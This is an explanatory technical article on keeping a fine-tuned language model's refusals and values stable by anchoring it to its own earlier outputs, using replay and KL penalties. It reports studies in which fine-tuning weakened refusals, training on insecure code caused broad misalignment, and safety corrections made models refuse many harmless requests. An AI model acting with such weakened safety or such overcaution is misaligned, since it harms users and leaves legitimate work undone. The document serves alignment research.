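# Training a model on its own earlier outputs to keep its values stable

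## Why further training changes a model's conduct, and what an anchor is

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, then use examples and feedback to train it to act as an assistant that follows instructions, turns down some requests and keeps a certain tone. Training usually continues after that, as when a company adds a skill or a customer adapts the model to its own business. Each round changes the same numerical weights that the earlier conduct depends on, so the model's refusals, honesty and character can shift even when the new data has nothing to do with them.

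One remedy is for developers to save a copy of the model before the new training and use the copy's responses, or the probabilities it gives to each token, in that training. Any such use of the earlier model is an anchor, because it pulls the model back towards its earlier conduct while the model learns something else.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning pairs each prompt with a response that somebody has chosen and adjusts the model's weights to make that response more probable. For a prompt x and a chosen response a, it minimises −ln p(a | x), which is a sum of one term per token. If the model gives the chosen token a probability of 0.1, the term is 2.3; it reaches zero only when the probability reaches 1. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that every other token counts as equally wrong, including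 tokens that would have begun a good answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the well-rated ones more probable and the poorly rated ones less so. This requires no chosen response. The score may come from an automatic check of the answer or from a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences between responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes current practice as a many-stage process that combines supervised fine-tuning with both kinds of reinforcement learning. Any later stage can therefore disturb the behavior that an earlier stage trained.

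Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model trains on text it has just produced, so this training can strengthen only responses that the model already gives at least occasionally. Supervised fine-tuning is usually off-policy, meaning the text comes from another source, and it can train the model to give responses it would almost never have written.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

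Neural networks tend to lose old learning when they are trained on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums that involved adding one, until it got them all right, and then on 17 sums that involved adding two. After a single pass through the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. The network used the same weights for both sets, and nothing in the second round of training rewarded it for keeping the first set right.

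Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that further training can also weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one pass on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. Before and after, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions from eleven categories of prohibited use. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of responses rated 5, the most harmful. It rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, another everyday instruction set, had a somewhat smaller effect. For Llama, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the harmfulness rate further.

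Qi and colleagues suggest two causes: the model forgets its earlier training, and helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, because a dataset of helpful answers pushes the model towards answering any request. If the model has merely forgotten, an anchor that reminds it should interfere little with the new training, but if the two goals conflict, each refusal the anchor restores may reduce the new helpfulness. The 2023 experiments do not show which cause matters more, although random noise does not explain how uneven the loss of harmlessness was. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories, in both models and with every harmless dataset.

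The same study also tried mixing examples of refusals into Alpaca before training GPT-3.5 Turbo on it. The harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000, all still well above the original 5.5%. However, the refusals came from a ready-made safety dataset rather than from GPT-3.5 Turbo itself, so the result is little evidence of how well the model's own earlier responses would have worked.

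Emergent misalignment is broad bad conduct that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. On a set of selected questions unrelated to coding, the model then gave misaligned answers, such as praise for Nazi ideology, 20% of the time, up from 0% before. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

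### Measuring how far a model has moved

An anchor needs a measure of the gap between the earlier model and the new one. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence between two distributions, P and Q, is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when calculated with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

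Suppose that the earlier model refuses a certain harmful request with probability 0.95 and complies with probability 0.05, and that after further training the figures are 0.70 and 0.30. From old to new, the divergence is

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.70) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30) = 0.290 − 0.090 ≈ 0.20 nats.

From new to old it is

0.70 × ln(0.70/0.95) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.05) = −0.214 + 0.538 ≈ 0.32 nats.

The old-to-new direction averages over the earlier model's responses, so it penalizes the new model for dropping a response that the earlier model often gave. The new-to-old direction averages over the new model's responses, so it penalizes the new model for adopting responses that the earlier model hardly ever gave. If the earlier model complied once in a thousand times and the new one complies once in twenty, the old-to-new divergence is only about 0.05 nats, because refusal is still the usual response.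 The new-to-old divergence is about 0.15 nats. If the new model never refused, the old-to-new divergence would be infinite. In work on distillation, the old-to-new direction is called forward KL and the new-to-old direction is called reverse KL.

In practice, the outcomes are tokens, with tens of thousands possible at each position, and the divergence adds up over the whole response. The formula doesn't distinguish good conduct from bad, so a perfect anchor for the 2023 GPT-3.5 Turbo would have returned its harmfulness rate to 5.5% and kept it there.

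There is some evidence that the old-to-new divergence tracks forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At similar scores on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning did not. Forgetting tracked the divergence, even though the divergence was measured only on the new task. A quadratic fit explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a toy experiment with images of digits.

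In the toy experiment, a small network had to say whether a digit was even or odd. Any even label counted as right for an even digit, so many labellings were equally correct. Supervised fine-tuning pushed the network towards one arbitrary labelling, while reinforcement learning let it settle on one near its existing outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which fully correct labelling lay closest to the original network and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it had with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended on how far the targets lay from the old model, whichever algorithm did the training. This is much of the case for anchors, because when a new task has many acceptable solutions, training can aim for one near the earlier model.

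The relationship looks weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. A larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting. Both works also mostly measured abilities, such as general knowledge, coding and common sense, and a model can keep those while changing which requests it refuses.

### Three procedures that share the name self-distillation

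In distillation, a student model learns to match the outputs or probabilities of a teacher. In self-distillation, the student and teacher have a common origin. According to Zhu and colleagues, the teacher may be the same model as the student, a previous version of it, or the same model given a different input. Researchers use the term "self-distillation" for procedures that have quite different effects on a model's conduct.

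*Matching a frozen earlier version.* The developer saves a copy of the model's weights, never updates that copy, and trains the current model to stay close to it on some set of prompts. The target for a given prompt therefore stays the same however long training runs.

**Training on the model's own sampled text.** In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), Yang, Pang and colleagues gave a model the reference answer to each training task, asked it to write its own response using that answer as a guide, and then fine-tuned it on those responses. Because the responses are in the model's own wording, its weights should need to change less. But the loss is computed only on those responses, so it doesn't measure how far the model has drifted on other prompts. If the model writes new responses after every round, they will also reflect any drift from earlier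 rounds.

*Training a model to match itself with extra text in the prompt.* Zhu and colleagues use a teacher to change the model's behaviour. The teacher's prompt includes the correct answer and the student's does not, and the student learns to predict each token as if it had the answer too. At every update, the teacher's weights move 1% of the way towards the student's. After 100 updates the starting weights make up about 37% of the teacher's weights, and after 500 less than 1%.

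Only the frozen earlier version provides a fixed point to return to. Methods can be hard to tell apart by name. Yang and colleagues called their rewriting method Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, and a 2026 method that puts a demonstration in the teacher's prompt has the same name.

### From pseudorehearsal to language models

The idea of an anchor is older than language models. The obvious way to prevent forgetting is rehearsal, which means training the network on some of the old material alongside the new, but often nobody has kept the old material. In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed a substitute called pseudorehearsal. Before the new training begins, the trainer feeds the network random inputs and records its outputs, then adds these pairs to the training mix in place of the missing data. A language model can go further and write plausible prompts and responses itself, which is called generative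 replay.

In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) used real pictures instead of made-up inputs. They wanted to teach an image classifier new categories without access to its original training pictures. They ran each new picture through the old network first, recorded the probabilities it gave to the old categories, and trained the network to keep those probabilities while it learned the new labels. They acknowledged that pictures for a new task may represent the old task's domain poorly, but the method worked well in their experiments, and the exact measure of similarity between the old and new outputs made little difference. At about the same time, the developers of A-LTM, a nearly identical method, concluded instead that the original data must be kept. Li and Hoiem attributed the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks. They had started with a network trained on a large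 dataset and added smaller ones, whereas A-LTM's developers had done the reverse.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) applied this line of work to language models' refusals. They treat safety training as the old task and a customer's data as the new one. They adapt several methods, including Learning without Forgetting and Dark Experience Replay, which stores old prompts with the earlier model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities.

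Li and Hoiem reason that if a network gives exactly the same outputs as before on all relevant images, its accuracy must also be the same. This argument is harder to apply to a model's conduct, because nobody can list the situations in which its honesty will matter, while one can say roughly which images are relevant to an image classifier.

### Values and familiar answers

A value here means a disposition that determines what a model does in cases nobody sampled. Surface behaviour is what the model does on familiar kinds of prompt. An anchor acts only on the model's outputs for prompts that somebody chose to include. The central question for the approach is whether keeping those outputs stable also keeps the disposition stable.

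The difference is easy to overlook because working definitions tend to leave it out. Alssum and colleagues count a model as safety-aligned if its output is safe for every example in a given safety dataset. That is a sensible target to optimise, but it describes only surface behaviour.

There is a reasonable case for optimism. The earlier model presumably produced its refusals with a general mechanism rather than by memorizing each one, and training starts from weights that still contain that mechanism. The easiest way to preserve a thousand varied responses may well be to leave the mechanism unchanged. Li and Hoiem's result mildly supports this, since keeping a model's outputs stable on pictures unrepresentative of the original task preserved its accuracy on that task.

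Work on emergent misalignment gives reasons to doubt that an anchor made of a model's earlier outputs will keep its values stable. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code usually still refuse explicit harmful requests, even though they behave badly elsewhere. Training on an anchor made up entirely of such refusals would do little to correct these models, because their refusals have barely changed. In another experiment, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. Training on identical outputs can therefore produce different dispositions, depending on what the surrounding text implies about why the model gave them. When questions asked for answers in the form of Python code, misaligned answers appeared even in models that had seemed aligned on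 the plain versions.

Testing whether an anchor has preserved a disposition or only particular answers requires three models: the earlier model, a copy trained on new data with the anchor, and a copy trained on the same data without it. The test compares them in situations unlike anything in the anchor's data. The unanchored copy must have drifted in these situations, since otherwise the anchor had no drift to prevent. If the anchored copy agrees with the earlier model there about as closely as it does on familiar prompts, allowing for the earlier model's variation between runs, the disposition has probably survived. If it agrees closely on familiar prompts but shifts towards the unanchored copy's behavior in the new situations, training has preserved the answers but not the disposition that produced them. Such a model might still decline to write a phishing email when asked outright, yet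 draft one without comment as the ninth step of an office task that the earlier model would have stopped.

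## Choosing the earlier model and preparing its responses

Before the new training starts, the developer has to prepare an anchor by picking a saved version of the model, collecting prompts for it, sampling its responses and deciding what to do with the bad ones. Most research on these choices concerns replay, which mixes examples of earlier conduct into the new training data.

### Which saved version to use

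The choice of earlier model matters because training on its outputs also preserves its faults. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) tested four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters before fine-tuning them. They gave each model risky prompts from four test sets and used WildGuard, a separate model trained to judge safety, to flag unsafe responses. The average share of unsafe responses, or "harmful score", was 0.60% for OLMo 2, 3.73% for Llama 3, 12.39% for Qwen2.5 and 37.25% for Mistral.

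The version saved just before the new training is the obvious candidate because it has every skill the developer wants to keep, but its behavior may already have worsened. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) worked on models that had been heavily trained in step-by-step reasoning, which can weaken refusals. The smallest of their Qwen3 models gave harmful responses to 68% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

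A developer can also use one version of a model to write prompts and another to answer them. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, taught models a series of language tasks, such as summarizing and translation, one after another. Before each new task, they gave the original base model two examples of an old task and had it write similar ones. They used the base model because fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's ability to imitate examples. The latest version then wrote fresh answers to the prompts in those new examples, and the researchers used clustering to select a varied subset.

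With this method, Llama-2-7b averaged 52.2 after training on five tasks in sequence, compared with 19.0 without replay and 50.3 when Huang and colleagues replayed 10% of the real old data. The model forgot more when they kept the base model's answers instead of the latest version's. The scores measure overlap with reference answers, so the experiment tested skills rather than values. Still, it suggests that the responses should come from the version whose conduct the developer wants, even if a different version writes the prompts.

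### Which prompts, and whose answers

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) compared several sources of prompts in *InstructReplay*. They fine-tuned three models of about four billion parameters on 9,600 short question-and-answer pairs about engineering or biomedicine. The models learned the facts but lost 28.1 points on average across five general benchmarks. The models had picked up the terse style of the new data, and their typical response on an instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20.

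Shi and colleagues then added an anchor that trained the model to match the original model's probabilities, and varied only the text used for anchoring. Without an anchor, accuracy on the instruction-following test fell by 44.9 points. Anchoring on the new question-and-answer pairs still left a fall of 43.3 points, although this version covered only about a tenth as many tokens as the others. Anchoring on text the model had written without a prompt reduced the fall to 14.2 points, and anchoring on its own answers to 9,600 general instructions reduced it to 2.6. With those answers, the average drop across the five benchmarks was 2.4 points. The new questions called for short factual answers, so anchoring on them did little to protect the model's ability to write long letters or worked solutions.

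Sampling without a prompt avoids the difficult task of collecting prompts that represent everything a model has learned. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama chat model only the marker that opens a text, and it produced things like the title of a medical trial, a passage on Cinderella and some Python code. Anchoring on this text almost eliminated the loss of general knowledge while the model learned a hardware description language. But such text contains no user requests for the model to refuse, so anchoring on it is unlikely to protect refusals.

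It also matters who wrote the answers. When Shi and colleagues kept the general instructions but replaced the model's own answers with answers from the dataset, the average loss rose from 3.1 to 7.5 points. Both versions trained on the answer text in the same way. The dataset's answers had a different style, and learning that style moved the model away from its earlier version. Shi and colleagues did not test whether general instructions also protect refusals.

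### How a model writes its own safety data

The developers of most models, even those with public weights, do not release the data used to train the models to refuse. Fang and colleagues' method, GR-SAP, uses the model to generate a substitute for this data. For each of 38 safety topics, including weapons, theft, privacy violation and hate speech, a prompt tells the model that it refused a specific request that raised concerns about that topic, and tells it to repeat the request and explain the refusal. The prompt also supplies the opening words of the model's reply, up to the point where the request should begin. No such refusal took place, so the model has to invent a plausible request.

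Fang and colleagues sampled 512 requests per topic, which comes to 19,456, and then applied three filters:

- They discarded the requests that a small language model found most and least predictable, about 5% at each end.
- Where two requests were nearly identical in meaning, they kept one.
- They removed requests that had little to do with their topic.

They then gave the remaining requests to the same model as ordinary user prompts and recorded its responses. WildGuard checked each response. If it flagged one as unsafe, they gave the model the request again, followed by the words "The above request is harmful. Please refuse it." They replaced the original response with the refusal. Preparing the data took about 13 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

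The sampling settings affect which responses end up in the data. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At 1, the model's probabilities apply unchanged, and lower values shift probability towards the likeliest tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to about 0.975 and 0.025. Fang and colleagues generated the requests at 1.0, for variety, and the responses at 0.8. For responses, Shi and colleagues used 1.0 and Lee and colleagues used 0.6. A low temperature removes some rare bad responses, but it also removes some of the earlier model's normal range of responses.

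### Two ways the substitute can be wrong

Theorem 1 in *GR-SAP* splits the gap between the original safety data and the substitute into two parts. Let D be the distribution of prompts in the original data and D′ the distribution of prompts the model invents. For a prompt x, let μ(·|x) be the distribution of responses in the original data and P(·|x) the model's own. Then

KL(original‖substitute) = KL(D‖D′) + E[KL(μ(·|x)‖P(·|x))],

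where E is the average over prompts from the original data. The first term is the mismatch of prompts and the second is the mismatch of responses. The proof takes a few lines. The probability of a prompt–response pair is the probability of the prompt times that of the response given the prompt, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum.

In a made-up example, half the original prompts concern weapons, half concern fraud, and the original response is always a refusal. Of the prompts the model invents, 80% concern weapons and 20% concern fraud. It refuses 99% of the weapons prompts and 80% of the fraud prompts. The mismatch of prompts is 0.22 nats and the mismatch of responses is 0.12, for a total of 0.34. Sampling more data from the same model changes neither figure.

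If the developer drops the bad responses, the second term falls to zero, but the first term rises to 0.29. It rises because the model fails more often on fraud prompts than on weapons prompts, so dropping failures removes more of the fraud prompts, where training data is most needed. If the developer instead rewrites the bad responses as refusals, every prompt stays in the data and the total falls to 0.22.

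Fang and colleagues argue that both mismatches are small in practice. They could check this only for OLMo 2, whose training data is public, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. The invented prompts scored 0.455 against the original ones and the responses scored 0.646, compared with averages of 0.293 and 0.244 for three public safety datasets. The substitute data is clearly closer to the original than the public data is, but 0.455 is hard to call a minimal mismatch. The theorem also concerns resemblance to the original safety data, which may have covered only part of what the developer cares about.

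### Keeping, dropping or correcting bad responses

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned each of the four models on five tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and medical questions. Replay made up 10% of the training examples. They ran every experiment three times, and for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 they also tested the stages of preparation separately. The table gives the average harmful score as a percentage.

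| Replay data | Llama 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.73 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned, no replay | 6.28 | 0.95 |
| Raw prompts and responses | 5.91 | 0.55 |
| Filtered prompts, all responses | 5.99 | 0.57 |
| Filtered prompts, bad responses dropped | 4.99 | 0.55 |
| Filtered prompts, bad responses rewritten | 0.58 | 0.50 |

For Llama 3, training on the model's raw responses had almost no effect. It lowered the harmful score by 0.37 points, which is within the variation between runs, and filtering the prompts added nothing. Dropping the bad responses helped a little, but the score stayed above its level before fine-tuning. Nearly all the improvement came from rewriting. Llama 3 generated the new refusals, but an outside judge decided which requests should be refused. The final score of 0.58% is also far below the original 3.73%, so the procedure changed the earlier model's behavior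 as well as protecting it.

OLMo 2 is a better example of an anchor in the strict sense. Its raw responses brought the harmful score down from 0.95% to 0.55%, about where it had started. The later steps had few bad responses to correct and made little difference. This was an easy test, though, because the model had drifted by only a third of a percentage point.

The other two models improved as well, from 16.41% to 10.70% for Qwen2.5 and from 45.54% to 13.68% for Mistral. Accuracy on the new tasks usually changed by less than a point, but Mistral's accuracy on the pronoun task fell from 82% to 73%, with large differences between runs. Replaying public safety data was much less reliable. BeaverTails, a widely used collection, raised Llama 3's harmful score to 31.60%, even though Fang and colleagues had removed the responses labelled unsafe.

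Fang and colleagues used WildGuard both to select the responses to rewrite and to score the final models, so the method may partly have trained models to score well on WildGuard. They did compare it with a second judge model, Llama Guard 3, on the models before fine-tuning. Both ranked the models in the same order, but their harm scores differed. Mistral's was 37.25% from WildGuard and 23.60% from Llama Guard.

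Fang and colleagues attribute the success of rewriting to the difficulty of the requests. They argue that a model learns little from requests it already refuses and more from those it wrongly answers, because these expose its weak points. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *DataRx*. They sorted harmful prompts by whether the model already gave a safe refusal, paired all of them with the same one-sentence refusal, and mixed one group or the other into fine-tuning. In all three models tested, the prompts that the model had failed on gave better protection. The refusal text was identical, so the difference must have come from the prompts.

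### Why more replay can hurt

A larger share of replay does not always protect the model better. Huang and colleagues found that more replay improved old skills. Fang and colleagues varied the share from zero to 30% and found that harmful scores usually fell as the share increased to 10%, then rose again. With 10% replay, Llama 3 trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a harmful score of 0.86% on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. With 30% replay, the score was 8.07%. After training on the other mathematics set, the score rose from 0.62% to 4.54%.

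*GR-SAP* attributes the worse result to noise from the large volume of added data, which blurs the line between requests the model should refuse and those it should answer. This explanation fits poorly with the paper's own theory. Its second theorem puts an upper limit on the loss of safety, and one part of that limit shrinks as the share of replay grows. Going from 10% to 30% cuts this part to about a quarter of its size, and the other parts do not depend on the share. The limit can't rule out a worse result, but it gives no reason to expect one. Extra task training can't be the cause either, because the total number of examples stayed at 7,168, so more replay meant fewer mathematics problems.

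Another possible explanation is that the rewritten refusals ran out at 30% replay. Fang and colleagues aimed for half of the replayed examples to be rewritten ones, if there were enough. That takes about 360 of them with 10% replay and about 1,075 with 30%. Unsafe responses typically made up less than 10% of the synthetic data, so there would have been too few to rewrite for 30% replay unless more than about 10,750 of the original 19,456 requests survived the filters. Unaltered responses would have filled the rest.

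Those unaltered responses would then have pulled Llama 3 back towards its original behaviour, and it originally scored 10.50% on WildJailbreak. The 8.07% may therefore mean that the anchor worked as designed on a model that behaved worse before correction than after it. But the number of rewritten refusals would not have fallen, so this explanation requires the additional unaltered responses to have counteracted them. That is possible if many of the additional responses were helpful answers to requests that only sounded dangerous. An experiment could test this by holding the number of rewritten refusals fixed and varying only the unaltered responses.

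### Telling the model to refuse before it answers

Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, guides the model before it responds, whereas GR-SAP corrects the responses afterwards. Before each harmful prompt, they add an instruction stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. Llama Guard 3 removes any response that is still unsafe. Harmless prompts have no added instruction. They then train the model on its responses to both kinds of prompt, leaving out the instruction so that the model learns to refuse without it.

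Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason for using the model's own responses. Suppose a model gives an acceptable response to some prompt with probability α. Any new distribution that contains only acceptable responses must have a KL divergence, measured from new to old, of at least −ln α nats. The model's own acceptable responses, kept in their original proportions, reach this minimum. The minimum is 0.11 nats if α is 0.9 and 4.6 nats if α is 0.01. When the acceptable response is a refusal, a model that refuses less often therefore has to change more, whoever writes the refusals.

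When α is small, the developer also needs many attempts to collect each acceptable response, about a hundred if α is 0.01. The instruction makes refusals common, but it may also change the kind of refusal the model gives, which would add to the divergence.

On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ThinkSafe cut the rate of harmful responses from 35% to 9% on HarmBench and from 38% to 7% on WildJailbreak. Refusals of harmless prompts in XSTest, a set of safe questions that contain alarming words, rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. The average score on reasoning tests went from 76.1 to 78.4. The refusals in the training data included the model's reasoning, which mattered for most models. When Lee and colleagues kept only the final refusals, the combined rate of harmful responses and wrong refusals in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 29.5% to 44.4%.

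They also tried leaving out the instruction. The model answered each prompt five times, and a prompt stayed in the data only if all five responses were safe. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the combined rate was then 21.3%, slightly worse than the original 19.6% and far worse than ThinkSafe's 4.5%. Llama 3 also did poorly when Fang and colleagues dropped its bad responses. However, the five-out-of-five rule is strict. It keeps 59% of the prompts that the model handles safely nine times out of ten, but only 3% of those it handles safely half the time. Keeping any prompt with at least one safe response would have retained 97% of that second group and might have worked much better.

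ThinkSafe depends on the earlier model being able to write a proper refusal, and Lee and colleagues note that a base model without safety training may not be able to. Both methods also depend on a judge that evaluates only one response at a time, and such a filter can miss some unwanted traits.

### Corrections can teach a model to refuse too much

One request that Llama 3 generated was for a vivid description of a murder scene for a crime novel, which Llama 3 then agreed to write. Fang and colleagues present this as an example of the harmful outputs their method rewrites, though many people would consider it an ordinary request from a novelist. They did not measure refusals of harmless requests. Their good results on mathematics and medical questions can't substitute for that measurement because, as *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out, task scores don't show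 how often a model refuses difficult but harmless requests.

The risk can be large. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) adapted the ThinkSafe procedure to teach the same Qwen3 model to refuse requests for political manipulation. A single attempt with the refusal instruction failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 19.88% of the prompts. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.20%. Training on these refusals alone lowered the rate of unsafe responses on three general tests from 26.26% to 0.14%, but raised refusals of the harmless XSTest prompts from 2% to 74%. A likely cause, described in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), is that a model often becomes safer by refusing a wider range of requests, including harmless ones that share words with harmful ones.

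Adding examples of harmless requests to the training data can reduce wrong refusals. The model refused 15.2% of XSTest prompts when López-Ávila and colleagues added helpful answers written by another model, and 5.2% when they used the trained model's own verified answers instead. They also wrote pairs of prompts on the same topic, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. Training on these pairs reduced wrong refusals of new harmless prompts of this kind from 32.9% to 4.2%, but it also reduced correct refusals of their harmful counterparts from 91.9% to 87.7%.

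The proportions need attention whenever the set grows. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose developers added many more refusals but kept the amount of general data fixed. The share of general data therefore fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and wrong refusals nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion solved most of the problem, but the model still refused some requests about helping a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of such requests. They tested these versions on only 34 harmless prompts, so the result is a rough guide.

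### A checklist for preparing an anchor

The 38 safety topics and the general instructions leave out much of what people mean by a model's character. None of the topics covers whether a model admits its mistakes, and a judge trained to spot harmful content will not detect flattery. A developer who wants to keep traits such as honesty has to write prompts that bring them out and judge the responses another way, such as by comparing them with known facts. The evidence for replay comes from refusals and general skills, so it is a reasonable guess that replay also preserves honesty, but this still needs testing.

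- Test each candidate version on harmful requests, on harmless requests that sound dangerous and on honesty, then freeze the one with the best conduct.
- Choose prompts from the situations in which the conduct matters, in the format that users will see. Cover ordinary tasks as well as safety.
- Include prompts that show honesty and character: a user who insists on a false claim, a weak essay whose author hopes for praise, a question the model cannot answer, or a long task in which the model has made an error that nobody has noticed.
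- Sample the responses from the chosen version itself, and keep its reasoning where it has any.
- Correct bad responses instead of dropping them, and have people check a sample of what the judge flagged.
- Pair harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, and keep the balance between them when the set grows.
- Start with about 10% replay and try several shares. Record how many of the responses are corrected ones, because a fixed set of the model's own responses can have costs of its own.

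## Adding the earlier model's responses or probabilities to new training

Once the prompts and responses are ready, the developer has to decide how they enter the new training. Most methods add a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on the new data + λ × anchor term

λ sets the weight of the anchor term. When λ is zero, the model trains only on the new data, while a very large λ keeps its outputs on the anchor term's prompts nearly unchanged. The methods differ in what the anchor term compares and which prompts it uses.

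### Four anchor terms side by side

In the table, p₀ and z₀ are the earlier model's probabilities and logits, and p and z are those of the model in training.

| Method | Anchor term | What the developer keeps | Extra cost | Prompts it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed text | −ln p(response given prompt) | Prompts and responses | Training on more examples | The stored prompts |
| Replayed logits | Squared difference between z and z₀ | Prompts, responses and logits | More examples, plus storage for the logits | The stored prompts |
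| Learning without Forgetting | A distance between old and new outputs | The earlier model, or its outputs on the new data | One run of the earlier model on the new data | The new prompts only |
| KL penalty | KL(p₀‖p), or the reverse | The earlier model | A run of the earlier model at each step | Any prompts the developer chooses |

Replaying text is the simplest method, because the developer only adds examples to the dataset. GR-SAP's generative replay works this way. Jupiter-N is a model built on Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Super. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing responses from the unmodified Nemotron model with some of its original training data, which Nvidia had published.

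*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) introduced replaying saved logits, using image classifiers. Buzzega and colleagues reasoned that logits carry more information than the correct label because they also show which wrong labels the network gave relatively high scores. They saved logits at many points during training, so their targets came from many versions of the network, whereas work on refusals usually takes all its targets from one frozen model.

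A language model's logits take up a lot of storage. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so at two bytes per logit, the logits for each token of a response need 64 kilobytes. The logits for 250 refusals of 200 tokens each fill 3.2 gigabytes. A developer can avoid storing them by keeping the earlier model in memory and recomputing the logits when needed.

Learning without Forgetting needs no old prompts, but without them it preserves old abilities less well when the new data look unlike the old. In Li and Hoiem's experiments, a network classified 57.1% of a set of everyday pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 55.9% after it learned to recognize indoor scenes with their method, and to 49.8% when it instead learned handwritten digits, which look nothing like the original pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning on the digits lowered accuracy to 47.0%, so their method prevented less than a third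 of the loss.

Developers can apply a KL penalty to the new data, which is a form of Learning without Forgetting, or to separate prompts. The penalty requires keeping the original model in memory alongside the one being trained, unless the developer uses LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that switching off the added weights restores the original model, though this requires an extra run of the model at each training step.

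Researchers have also limited the penalty to safety-related text. *Two to Tango* (2026) describes a version that needs only safety-related prompts, not stored responses. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies the penalty only to safety-related tokens, leaving the rest of each response free to change.

A value of λ chosen for one of these terms does not carry over to another, or even to a different version of the same term. For example, a squared difference summed over 32,000 logits is 32,000 times as large as the same difference averaged over them.

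### One sampled token or the whole distribution

On text that the earlier model wrote, replayed text and a KL penalty push in the same direction on average. The old-to-new divergence is

KL(p₀‖p) = E[ln p₀] − E[ln p],

where E is the average over the earlier model's outputs. Training cannot change the first part. The second part is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on text sampled from the earlier model, so reducing one reduces the other.

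Training on the earlier model's responses is noisier than matching its probabilities. Suppose the earlier model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the model in training already agrees. The gradient of the KL penalty with respect to the logits is p − p₀, which is zero here, so the penalty doesn't change the model. A stored response contains only one of the two tokens. If it is the likelier one, training raises that token's logit in proportion to 0.1. If it is the other, training lowers the likelier token's logit in proportion to 0.9. Over many samples these changes cancel, because the likelier token appears nine times as often, but in a small set of stored responses they may not.

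The noise from using sampled text instead of full probabilities can be modest. When Shi and colleagues anchored on the model's own answers to general instructions, general ability fell by an average of 2.4 points with full probabilities and 3.1 with the sampled text alone.

The choice between training directly on replay text and using a KL penalty matters much more when the text didn't come from the earlier model. In their experiment with a hardware description language, Marek and colleagues also used the training data of another model, OLMo 3, as replay text. Training directly on it made the model forget more than it did with no anchor, while a KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated forgetting. Direct training teaches the model something new, to write like the replay text, whereas the penalty only trains it to predict that text as the earlier model would have. For the same reason,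 a KL penalty can't teach a refusal that the earlier model would not have given.

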